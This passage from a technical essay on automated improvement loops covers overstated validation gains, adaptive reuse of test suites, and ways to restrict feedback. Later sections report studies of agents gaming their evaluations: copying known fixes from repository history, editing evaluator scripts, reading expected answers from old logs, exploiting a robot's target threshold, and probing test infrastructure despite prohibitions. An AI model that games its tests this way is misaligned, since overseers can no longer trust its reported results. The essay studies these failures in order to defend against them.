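A good starting instruction makes the problem worse because it leaves less real gain to find. When Hu and Tang restarted Qwen3.5-4B from its better TREC instruction, loops with 16 items appeared to gain 14.8 points on average but actually lost 1.5. With 256 items, the apparent gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added four of the eight seeds after the first results were in, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the planned one.

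### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also measured two widely used optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA picks its final prompt by validation score. MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of proposed instructions, using earlier scores to decide what to try next. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a 27B model wrote the instructions. Each pair below gives the gain on the validation set and then the real gain on 600 held-out items, averaged over five seeds.

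| Optimiser and task | 16 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8, really 19.2 | 15.9, really 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8, really 1.2 | 2.9, really 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2, really −0.9 | 1.0, really −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2, really 5.8 | 12.1, really 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0, really −1.6 | 2.5, really 0.1 |

The 38.8-point gain on TREC is 19.6 points larger than the real gain. About 14 of these points come from the returned prompt, which scored higher on the 16 items than on the held-out ones. The other 5.5 come from the starting prompt, which by chance scored too low on the 16 items. Selection did not cause this second error, but subtracting the first score from the last includes it. These errors do not affect GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test sets.

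The larger validation set did not help GEPA find better prompts. These runs all had the same budget of 1,000 scored answers, and small validation sets left far more of it for search. GEPA made 38 to 45 rewriting attempts with 16 items and only 3 to 5 with 256. The extra search apparently made up for poorer choices among the prompts. On TREC, results were similar in longer runs of 2,250 scored answers, with real gains of 18.5 points from 16 items and 19.0 from 256.

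MIPROv2 tried 24 combinations regardless of the set's size, and almost always drew on the same list of instructions. The larger set therefore required 16 times as much evaluation and could improve only the choice among combinations. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain, and all five seeds improved. With 16 items, several instructions sometimes tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

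The best-of-K formula predicted too little overstatement for GEPA. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. GEPA adds a prompt to its pool only after an initial test and uses validation scores to choose which prompts to develop, so the pool it finally picks from is already skewed towards prompts that suit the validation set.

### How much the effect varies between searches

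A test suite can overstate the gain even when the proposer never sees the tests. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) ran a loop that made 100 attempts to improve one prompt for six kinds of reasoning task. With 60 test items, the suite overstated the gain by 4.6 points when the proposer never saw the items and by 6.8 points when its examples were drawn from them. With 240 items, the overstatement was about 1 point in both cases, too small to distinguish from zero.

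*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) describes a loop that improves the software around a video-understanding model. The largest search space gave a validation gain of 13.9 points but a held-out gain of 3.5. Among the first 87 candidates, at least 94% of the accepted changes had measured gains within 1.96 standard errors of zero, too small to distinguish from noise individually.

The effect was very small in *Athanor* (2026), where four agents spent 104 hours improving the training of a language model. The agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates with new random seeds. The original score was higher than the later average for 19 of them, but only by 0.4 points on average across all 23, and never by more than 1.1. That hardly matters next to the overall rise from 16.1 to about 66. However, new seeds only reveal luck in the model's answers, not luck in the choice of tasks.

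A score can fall on retesting for reasons other than selection. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two ways of searching for reward functions. On fresh seeds, all three finalists from an evolutionary search scored lower, consistent with the winner's curse, but all three from a random search scored higher. The fresh seeds may have been easier or harder for particular candidates than the seeds used in the search.

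### Lock-in

The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. Suppose an incumbent with a true pass rate of 60% scored 66% by luck. A candidate with a true rate of 63% is a real improvement, but it will usually score below 66% and lose. This is *lock-in*, where a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates, including better ones. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) describes the same problem in evolutionary algorithms, where a search can get stuck for a long time because every new candidate looks worse than a lucky parent.

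Some of Hu and Tang's results fit this account. If an incumbent's lucky score acts as a hidden threshold, the changes that beat it should add less new luck than the model predicts for a fresh suite. With 16 items, later accepted changes overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, against a predicted 9.7. First-round changes, which faced an incumbent that had not been selected for its score, overstated theirs by an average of 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0.

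Lock-in has not been proved to make the loops reject real improvements. In late rounds, 14% of rewrites showed held-out gains of between 0 and 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so these rewrites may not have been improvements. A candidate can also pass the same items that the incumbent passed by luck, and then that luck gives the incumbent no advantage.

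Lock-in may even protect a loop whose proposals are mostly bad. In Chen and colleagues' null run, the hundredth version has only a 1% chance of winning because it has to beat 99 earlier scores. If the loop instead compared each proposal with the incumbent on fresh items, a proposal with no effect would win about half the time, so about 50 out of 99 would be accepted. If the proposals were slightly harmful, the system would get worse without limit, even though each accepted change would look like a gain.

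In one TREC setting, Hu and Tang drew a new 64-item suite every round. These loops accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, while loops that reused a suite accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh suites and 21.3 with a reused suite. This suggests that reusing a suite protects against harmful changes, but the result rests on three seeds, and the loops with fresh suites also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

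Theory gives some support to leaving the incumbent's score alone. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a simple algorithm that changes a string of bits and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit during scoring. If the algorithm never rescores its current string, it still finds the best one efficiently when noise affects a constant fraction of evaluations. If it rescores the string at every comparison, the noise rate it can tolerate falls roughly as the inverse square of the string's length. Without rescoring, the algorithm can overcome a falsely high score by finding a string whose true score is that high, while each rescoring adds another chance for error.

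Antipov and Doerr found little earlier proof that one lucky score does lasting harm. However, their algorithm can always reach a better string by flipping the right bit, while a loop that is already close to the best its proposer can produce may never find a candidate good enough to match a lucky score.

### Expected false gain by suite size

The final table applies the null formula to different suites, assuming that any two versions differ on 10% of the items. For another share q, the entries scale by √(q/10%). This factor is 1.4 when q is 20% and 2.2 when q is 50%, the share that independent errors would produce at a 50% pass rate. The candidate count should cover everything the team scored on the suite, including abandoned runs. The entries for 16 items are rough because each item is worth more than 6 points and ties are common.

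Single runs vary around these averages. With 100 items and 100 candidates, the false gain has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, mostly because of luck in the starting score. Selection alone could easily produce a reported gain of 6 points, but probably not one of 11.

| Items in the suite | 10 candidates | 30 candidates | 100 candidates | 300 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
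| 16 | 8.9 points | 11.5 | 14.0 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

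## Deciding how much of the suite the loop may see

The null run assumed that the proposer learns nothing from the suite. Most real proposers learn from it, because they see scores, failed items or at least which version the loop kept, and they write the next change in response. This is *adaptive reuse*, where the tests used to judge a candidate also helped shape it. It can do more damage than the winner's curse, because a single candidate can accumulate what the proposer learned over many rounds.

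### Combining results instead of picking the best

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which a public leaderboard scores submissions against hidden labels. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to a list of yes/no questions, discards the sets that score below half, and then submits the majority answer of the rest to each question. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these slight advantages.

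On 100 questions, the best of 100 random submissions scores about 62.5% on average, while the majority vote scores about 71%. With 400 submissions, these scores rise to 65% and 86%. All of these answers would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n questions, the majority vote's false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), while the false gain from picking the best of k random submissions grows only with √((log k)/n).

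A large test set does not by itself prevent overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The best of a million random classifiers would score only about 52.4% on a set of that size.

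A language model is unlikely to find a majority-vote attack by chance, but if it can read a failed item, it can take the more direct route of writing the answer, or a rule that fits only that item, into the system. These fixes add up across rounds, as the votes do.

### A stress test with 20 examples

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested a loop that edited the software around a language model. The model answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each round, the proposer changed either how the system chose paragraphs for the model to read or a memory of past cases. The same 20 examples supplied the feedback for new proposals and the scores for greedy acceptance. Gao and colleagues tracked progress on 100 other questions and averaged the results over five runs.

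The gain on the 20 examples reached 24.4 points. The gain on the test questions peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and fell to −2.2 by round 10, so by then the suite overstated the improvement by about 27 points. If any two versions differed on 10% of the items, the null formula would give a false gain from luck alone of only about 8 points for ten candidates. Chance could have produced the final loss of 2.2 points, but it can't explain why a 24-point gain failed to appear on new questions.

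In one accepted change, the proposer took a question the system had failed, about a Lady Gaga remix album, and stored it in memory with its correct answer. When the loop scored the candidate on the same question, the memory supplied the answer and the item's score went from 0 to 1. But the system also retrieved this memory for other questions that shared a word with it, such as "album", which changed which paragraphs the model could read. On a test question about a South Korean boy group's debut album, the model no longer saw the paragraph naming the group's founder. Across the test set, 13 items scored lower and none scored higher, and the average fell from 54.6% to 48.0%.

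This was a stress test, with a tiny suite and a memory that could store answers and shared limited space with the evidence. It shows that a loop can fit its suite almost completely while learning nothing useful, but it doesn't show how often ordinary loops do so.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The evidence from machine-learning research is much more reassuring. By 2018, researchers had been choosing image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and many suspected that the published accuracies had become meaningless. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 10% for a broad range of models, but the newest models lost less than the older ones. If adaptive reuse of the original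 test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most past results to learn from.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same group, extends the work to ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. Accuracy again fell, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This matters for improvement loops because they depend more on a suite comparing versions correctly than on its absolute scores being right.

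*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred competitions hosted on the site Kaggle. The analysis compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The paper also cites a large 2025 reanalysis of automated searches over training settings, which found that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild. Occasionally it was bad enough that the search chose settings worse than the default.

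This may be partly because competing models make mostly the same predictions, which leaves less for a search to exploit. Large test sets probably help too. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the standard ImageNet evaluation set has 50,000.

### Research agents and 32-token strategies

Bertran and colleagues tested whether this robustness holds when a language model does the research. An *explorer* agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited a training script, trained a model and asked for its score on a validation set, much as in autoresearch. The eight tasks were:

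- two sets of tabular data, one from a census and one synthetic
- sentiment classification
- image classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet
- a diffusion model, which generates images
- a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer
- a small language model.

The validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for the language model. The explorer could request scores but could not open the validation files. In all eight tasks, its validation scores stayed close to its scores on a separate holdout set over runs of up to several hundred iterations.

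Bertran and colleagues suggest that this happens because good strategies are short. A successful training recipe consists mostly of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A recipe that fits into a line of shorthand can encode little about the peculiarities of one validation set.

To test this, a second agent read the explorer's records and compressed the strategy behind each improvement into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh *reproducer* agent then received only that prompt, the training data and some starter code. In 38 of 41 cases, the reproducer's model scored within 5% of the explorer's on the validation set, or beat it. The three failures came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and raising the limit to 64 tokens left the total at 38. Reproducers given a blank prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the short prompts carried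 the later improvements. One language-model recipe with about 30 non-default choices could still be reproduced from a 16-token prompt, but the result was worse with 8 tokens.

Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score the explorer received after each attempt with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On holdout data, explorers given only this bit matched or slightly exceeded those given full scores in all eight tasks, with three runs of each kind per task. This is probably because the agents were choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough for a yes or no to be informative.

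That result may not fully apply to a loop that edits prompts against 100 items. The bit is usually right with thousands of validation examples, but in the earlier worked example, a 2-point improvement showed up as a gain on 100 items only 74% of the time. The explorers also had large training sets, which many loops lack.

### Making the agents overfit on purpose

If short strategies are the explanation, overfitted gains should be hard to compress. Bertran and colleagues tested this prediction by telling the explorers to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and giving them the validation examples and labels. For five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and for two of the five they added wrong labels that reward memorisation.

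The agents exploited this access on every task, usually by training on the validation data. Of 102 recorded improvements, 38 were overfitted, meaning the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. For each improvement, the researchers then gave a fresh reproducer a strategy prompt of up to 128 tokens, four times the length of the shortest prompts in the main experiment. They flagged a result if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted results (100% sensitivity) and 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

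These figures probably overstate how well the test would work as a routine check. Training on the validation data is a blatant exploit, and a reproducer without that data can't copy it. A system that had slowly adapted to its suite through hundreds of scores might be harder to catch. In this experiment, 86% of the flagged results were truly overfitted, but if only 5% of a loop's results were overfitted, the same error rates would mean that only about 36% of the flagged results were.

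The test is most useful to a team that has no audit set, since a team with one can measure the gap directly. It requires at least one extra training run per result. For a prompt optimiser, a team could run a comparable test by describing the prompt's strategy in a sentence or two and asking a fresh model to write a new prompt from that description. The new prompt should keep general advice but lose any memorised fact about a single question. Bertran and colleagues did not test this version.

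### The description-length bound

A short mathematical argument explains why narrow feedback limits overfitting.

1. Take one system, fixed before anyone looks at the suite. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, its score on n independent items differs from its true performance by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
2. Suppose the final system must be one of M possibilities, all fixed in advance. The probability that any of them has an error larger than ε is at most M times as large.
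3. Set that probability equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M systems has an error of at most

ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

The second step still works for an adaptive loop, even though the loop writes its candidates in response to the suite, because the suite can influence them only through the replies the loop receives. With the loop's random choices held fixed, we could list every possible sequence of replies and the system the loop would produce for each. That list does not depend on the suite. If the replies contain k bits in total, there are at most 2^k sequences, so M is at most 2^k. Dwork and colleagues give a general form of this argument, which holds no matter how cleverly the proposer uses the replies.

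Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements on 5,000 items. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. A sequence with seven improvements is therefore fixed by the positions of the other six among 49 attempts, which gives about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits. They wanted 95% confidence across all seven improvements at once, so δ for each is 0.05/7. Then

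ε = √(ln(2 × 14,000,000 × 7/0.05)/10,000) = 0.047

or 4.7 points. For the first model, where there is only one possible sequence, the same formula gives 2.4 points. A tighter version for pass/fail scores roughly halves the interval when accuracy is around 94%. The gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed with one-bit feedback on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

More detailed feedback weakens the guarantee quickly. If the loop saw the exact score after each of the 50 attempts, the bound for a suite of 5,000 items would be about 21 points. If it saw which items passed, a single round would raise the bound to 59 points, whatever the size of the suite, because a list of n pass/fail results contains n bits.

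The guarantee is also weak for small suites. With the same 50 attempts and seven improvements, the bound is 10.5 points for a suite of 1,000 items and 33 points for one of 100. These are worst cases, and Bertran's explorers did not overfit noticeably even when they saw exact scores. A wide bound therefore leaves overfitting possible but isn't evidence that it has occurred.

The 32-token experiment depends on the same distinction. If each token has 100,000 possible values, the bound for a 32-token prompt on 5,000 items is about 20 points, which is loose. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model. The experiment's main evidence is that reproducers without access to the validation set obtained nearly the same results.

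### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both methods, published in 2015, let an analyst query the same test set many times while limiting how much each answer reveals.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* uses an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst may examine a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the holdout set. For each query, Thresholdout compares the results on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

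The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single holdout item, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst can't gradually reconstruct the set. In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

An improvement loop could use the same scheme, with the examples the proposer reads as the training set and the selection suite as the holdout. But Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires far more data than most loops have. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 10 points and a budget of 10, it requires about 14 million items. They used 10,000 items in their simulations, with less cautious settings than the proof requires, and say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

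Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and closer to what a loop already does. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. An attacker can't tell a slightly better submission from a worse one, and with a step of 5 points the published score can rise at most about 20 times. This leaves few possible sequences of replies, so the counting argument applies. For k submissions and n items, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas under the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard that publishes every score, it grows as √(k/n).

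Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to one standard error of the paired difference. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few places changing among the top ten. Kaggle's leaderboard had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's scores stayed nearly accurate, while ordinary leaderboard scores became badly inflated.

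Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder also explains why reusing a holdout set is often harmless. An analyst who uses the set only to check whether the latest version scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. A greedy loop comes close to this, but it accepts any gain, however small.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Four proposing agents that each keep their own best score and share what they learn are like one participant with four accounts. Giving them a common incumbent and a single record of replies avoids the need for extra items.

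### Suite size, access and bits

| Study | Suite | What shaped the candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, stress test | 20 questions | Feedback on the same items, including answers | +24.4 points on the suite, −2.2 on test questions |
| Hamm and Zhang | 60 items | Examples from the suite, or none | Overstated by 6.8 points, or 4.6 |
| Hamm and Zhang | 240 items | Examples from the suite, or none | Overstated by about 1 point in both cases |
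| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | 5,000 to 50,000 examples | Scores, or one bit | Validation and holdout results stayed close |
| Bertran and colleagues, deliberate overfitting | Mostly 200 to 5,000 examples | The items and their labels | 38 of 102 results overfitted by more than 10% |
| Dwork and colleagues, pure noise | 10,000 examples | A separate result for each of 10,000 attributes | 63% reported, 50% true |

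These findings are compatible once we separate three factors. The size of the suite determines how much the loop can exploit chance variation in scores. Access to the items determines whether the system can learn the answers. The number of bits in the feedback limits how much a proposer can learn about the suite when it can't read the items.

The loop's access to the suite seems to matter most. On three tasks in Bertran and colleagues' overfitting experiment, the agents trained on the validation set even though it kept its full size. But the researchers changed the instructions and the access together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Hamm and Zhang's results suggest that showing the system a few examples does less damage than letting it store or train on them, and that the damage shrinks as the suite grows.

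Hiding the items from the loop isn't enough when the suite is small. Hu and Tang's proposers never saw the selection items, yet scores on the 16-item suites still badly overstated the results. Narrow feedback limits how far a loop can fit its suite, but the winning candidate can still score highest partly by luck.

### Ranking the feedback options

The options below are ordered from most to least revealing. The middle column gives a rough upper limit on how much one round can reveal about a suite of 100 pass/fail items, though an actual reply usually reveals less.

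| Feedback from the selection suite | Limit per round | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts with correct answers | Many thousands of bits | The proposer can copy answers into the system |
| A written summary of the failures | Hundreds to thousands of bits | Useful for diagnosis, but it may quote particular items |
| Pass or fail for each item | 100 bits | The proposer can combine results item by item |
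| The exact score | 6.7 bits | The proposer can learn from small, random differences |
| A score rounded to 5 points, shown only after a clear gain | 4.5 bits | Most replies reveal only that there was no clear gain |
| Accepted or rejected | 1 bit | The proposer learns only which changes won |

The effect of feedback depends on what it reveals as well as how many bits it contains. A note that the system often misreads dates could help on thousands of new tasks, while a shorter note giving the answer to one task helps only on that task. Gao and colleagues say that in their own loop, a few failed cases and a summary of common error types reveal different things and may inflate later scores by different amounts.

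Transcripts are too useful to give up altogether. GEPA, for example, has a language model read them to diagnose what went wrong, which it can't do from a bare rejection. The best arrangement for most loops is therefore to split the tests. The proposer reads full transcripts from one pool, and a separate selection suite returns only whether the loop accepted the change. If a team gives 30 of its 100 items to the proposer, the standard error on the remaining 70 is about 20% higher than it would be on all 100, a modest loss of precision for keeping the selection answers hidden from the proposer.

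If the loop makes no progress with one-bit feedback, the next thing to try is a rounded score shown only after a clear gain. Exact scores are reasonable when the suite has several thousand items. Pass/fail lists and transcripts from the selection suite are hard to justify at any size, because a separate pool can provide the same kind of diagnosis.

The software has to enforce the restriction. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace and returned results through a single evaluation command, because instructions alone might not have stopped an agent from looking. Logs must also be kept out of reach, since a proposer that can open the loop's results folder has full access whatever its prompt contains. If the suite comes from a public benchmark, the proposer may also have memorised some of the items during training, and limiting feedback can't undo that.

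## Finding what the tests let through

Restricting feedback limits how much a loop can learn about its test suite, but it doesn't fix the suite's flaws. If one proposal in two hundred happens to trigger a fault in the grader, the loop will keep it, even if the grader returns only one bit of feedback.

The proposer can do any of this without intending to. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That definition suits improvement loops, because an edit that exploits the tests by accident can raise the score as much as a deliberate trick and do the same harm.

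Five kinds of defect account for most of the published cases:

| Defect | How a candidate gains points | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | Wrong output passes | Add cases that known wrong solutions fail |
| Answers within reach | The system looks the answer up | Remove stored answers, history and network access |
| A grader the system can alter | The change affects the scoring code or its data | Compute the score outside the system's reach |
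| A threshold that stands in for the task | The system meets the number without doing the job | Check the end result as well |
| A persuadable model judge | Wrong work looks right | Make the judge produce its own answer first |

### Tests too weak to reject wrong work

Automatic program repair used loops of this kind long before language models could write code. GenProg, which mutated faulty C code until it passed the project's tests, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Some test scripts checked that the program exited normally but not that its output was right, and most of the reported patches failed once the researchers compared outputs. The overwhelming majority of the patches amounted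 to deleting functionality. The researchers then built a repair program that could only delete code, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Modern coding benchmarks have much better tests, but code that passes them is often still not good enough for a project to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from 2024 and 2025 agents, and some of the objections were about code quality rather than wrong behaviour. A loop that selects on those tests gets no signal about either kind of problem.

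Some tests are wrong, and a loop can remove good behaviour to pass them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-improvement loops on contract review, compliance review and code assessment. A fault in the pipeline that imported human decisions had changed some "violation" labels to "no violation". The system correctly reported that a contract lacked certain tax clauses, but the test suite marked the report as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

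Another of Wahi's loops was meant to make a model's ratings of code match reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the model stopped giving ratings, and the test software silently recorded a 3 for every reply. The reference ratings happened to average closer to 3 than the old prompt's 4s and 5s did, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop promoted the broken prompt. A person reviewing the run caught the error. Wahi's field report covers small test suites without controlled comparisons, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. But the fault is easy to introduce, because supplying a default value for unreadable output looks like ordinary defensive programming.

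### Answers within reach

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that have since been fixed, and the fixes may still be online or in the repository's history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain from the coding tool company Cursor, measured how often agents use those fixes. Cursor had a model review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

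Copying inflated the score by much less than its frequency suggests. Runs that retrieved the fix account for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Some of the 14 points may also have come from legitimate uses of the internet.

A constant 14-point inflation would do little harm to a loop, because it would raise the incumbent's and the candidate's scores equally and cancel in a paired comparison. A change that makes the system cheat more often is more harmful. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A loop that edits prompts could try a similar instruction, measure a gain and keep it. Because the instruction looks innocent, nobody would find an exploit by reading the change.

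Answers also leak from the loop's own records. In Wahi's early runs, the system under test could open folders containing results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. It scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite, but only 68.1% in a sandbox without those files or any tools. The perfect score revealed the leak because one of the 47 cases had been written incorrectly. To pass it, the system had to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no system would do without seeing the expected answer.

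Telling models not to look for answers reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit prohibitions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given a prohibition. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, which suggests that a prohibition can push a model from a way of cheating that a team knows about to one that it doesn't.

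### Graders the system can alter

In machine-learning projects, the script that computes the score often sits in the same folder as the code an agent edits. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents under four levels of protection on credit-risk prediction, image classification and sentiment classification. A separate reference script computed the true score.

The first experiments used scripted attacks, which show what is possible. Without protection, the attacks succeeded every time, both at tampering with the evaluator and at reading test data during training. Scoring with a clean outside copy of the evaluator stopped only the tampering, and denying access to the test data stopped only the leak. Using both measures together blocked both attacks in all 120 episodes for each of two language models.

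Ordinary agents, told only to improve the metric, tried to change the evaluator in about half of their episodes, and none read the test data. The 50% rate is a poor guide to other agents. It counts any edit to the scoring script, whatever its purpose. Atinafu and Cohen used two open chat models, one of them very small and both far weaker than the proposers that teams use in late 2026. They also used two agent designs, and the rate was one half for each model, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

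The result for locking is more useful because it doesn't depend on how often an agent tries. With the evaluator locked, no attempt affected the score. Locking raised the median running time of ordinary agents by 25 to 31%, partly because the agents triggered more rounds of evaluation. In control episodes where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2% to the running time.

### Thresholds met without doing the task

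*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which coding agents rewrote a simulated robot's software for several weeks. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, after moving anything already there. Each proposed change had to fix the recorded failure that prompted it, then outperform the old version on fresh scenes and on a task that the agent proposing it never saw. These tests were stricter than those most loops use. Changes kept passing them over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

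One cause was that the agent exploited the check for whether the robot had reached its target. The check used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface, which met the threshold whether or not the arm could then grasp anything. The few successes on a simpler task, moving an object to a sink, were mostly accidents in which the robot let go of the object and it happened to fall in.

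Another cause was that the fixes suited only the cases the loop had recorded. The agents' image models could find shelves but not tell which was the top one, so the agents wrote geometric rules instead. The skill for finding the shelf grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts, it always solved one of the two recorded scenes and never solved the other. A fix that passed every test in round 36 stopped working when the robot's programs and camera angles changed.

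Even real improvements could be too narrow to matter. Wang expresses the chance of completing the task as a product, in which each factor is the chance of completing one step after all the earlier ones have succeeded:

chance of success = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

The fridge task had about fifteen steps. If each succeeded 80% of the time, the robot would finish 3.5% of its attempts, and a perfect first step would raise that only to 4.4%. If any later step always failed, improving the first would not help. The robot rarely got far enough to fail at later steps, so almost all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first.

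The run was one long experiment, and the agents switched models partway through, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed. Still, the run shows how much work a test harness can need. People repaired this one about twice for every skill change the loop accepted, and the loop made its best early progress after one such repair. At first the evaluator misidentified the problem when the condiments were out of view. Once it reported that they were out of every camera's view, the agents acquired a planning model and built a working search skill.

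Testing only the whole task would not have solved the problem, because a loop cannot tell which changes help when every attempt fails. Tests of single steps are therefore often necessary. The loop should still run the full task regularly and report that result separately, so that readers can see when a long series of accepted changes has had no effect on it.

### Judges that can be persuaded

When no program can check an answer, loops often use a language model to grade it. Without a correct answer to compare against, such a judge can only assess whether the work looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested how optimisation affects such scores. A model from the Qwen3 family answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and then trained towards those it accepted and away from those it rejected. Zhou compared the final answers with the true ones, which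 the judge never saw.

The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while exact-match accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The result held over three seeds on 1,319 questions. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 51 points before training, so the untrained judge was poor, and training widened the gap to 74 points. In a control run that rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed.

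A simple identity explains the size of the gap. Let A be the share of answers that are right, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

pass rate − A = (1 − A)·F − A·M

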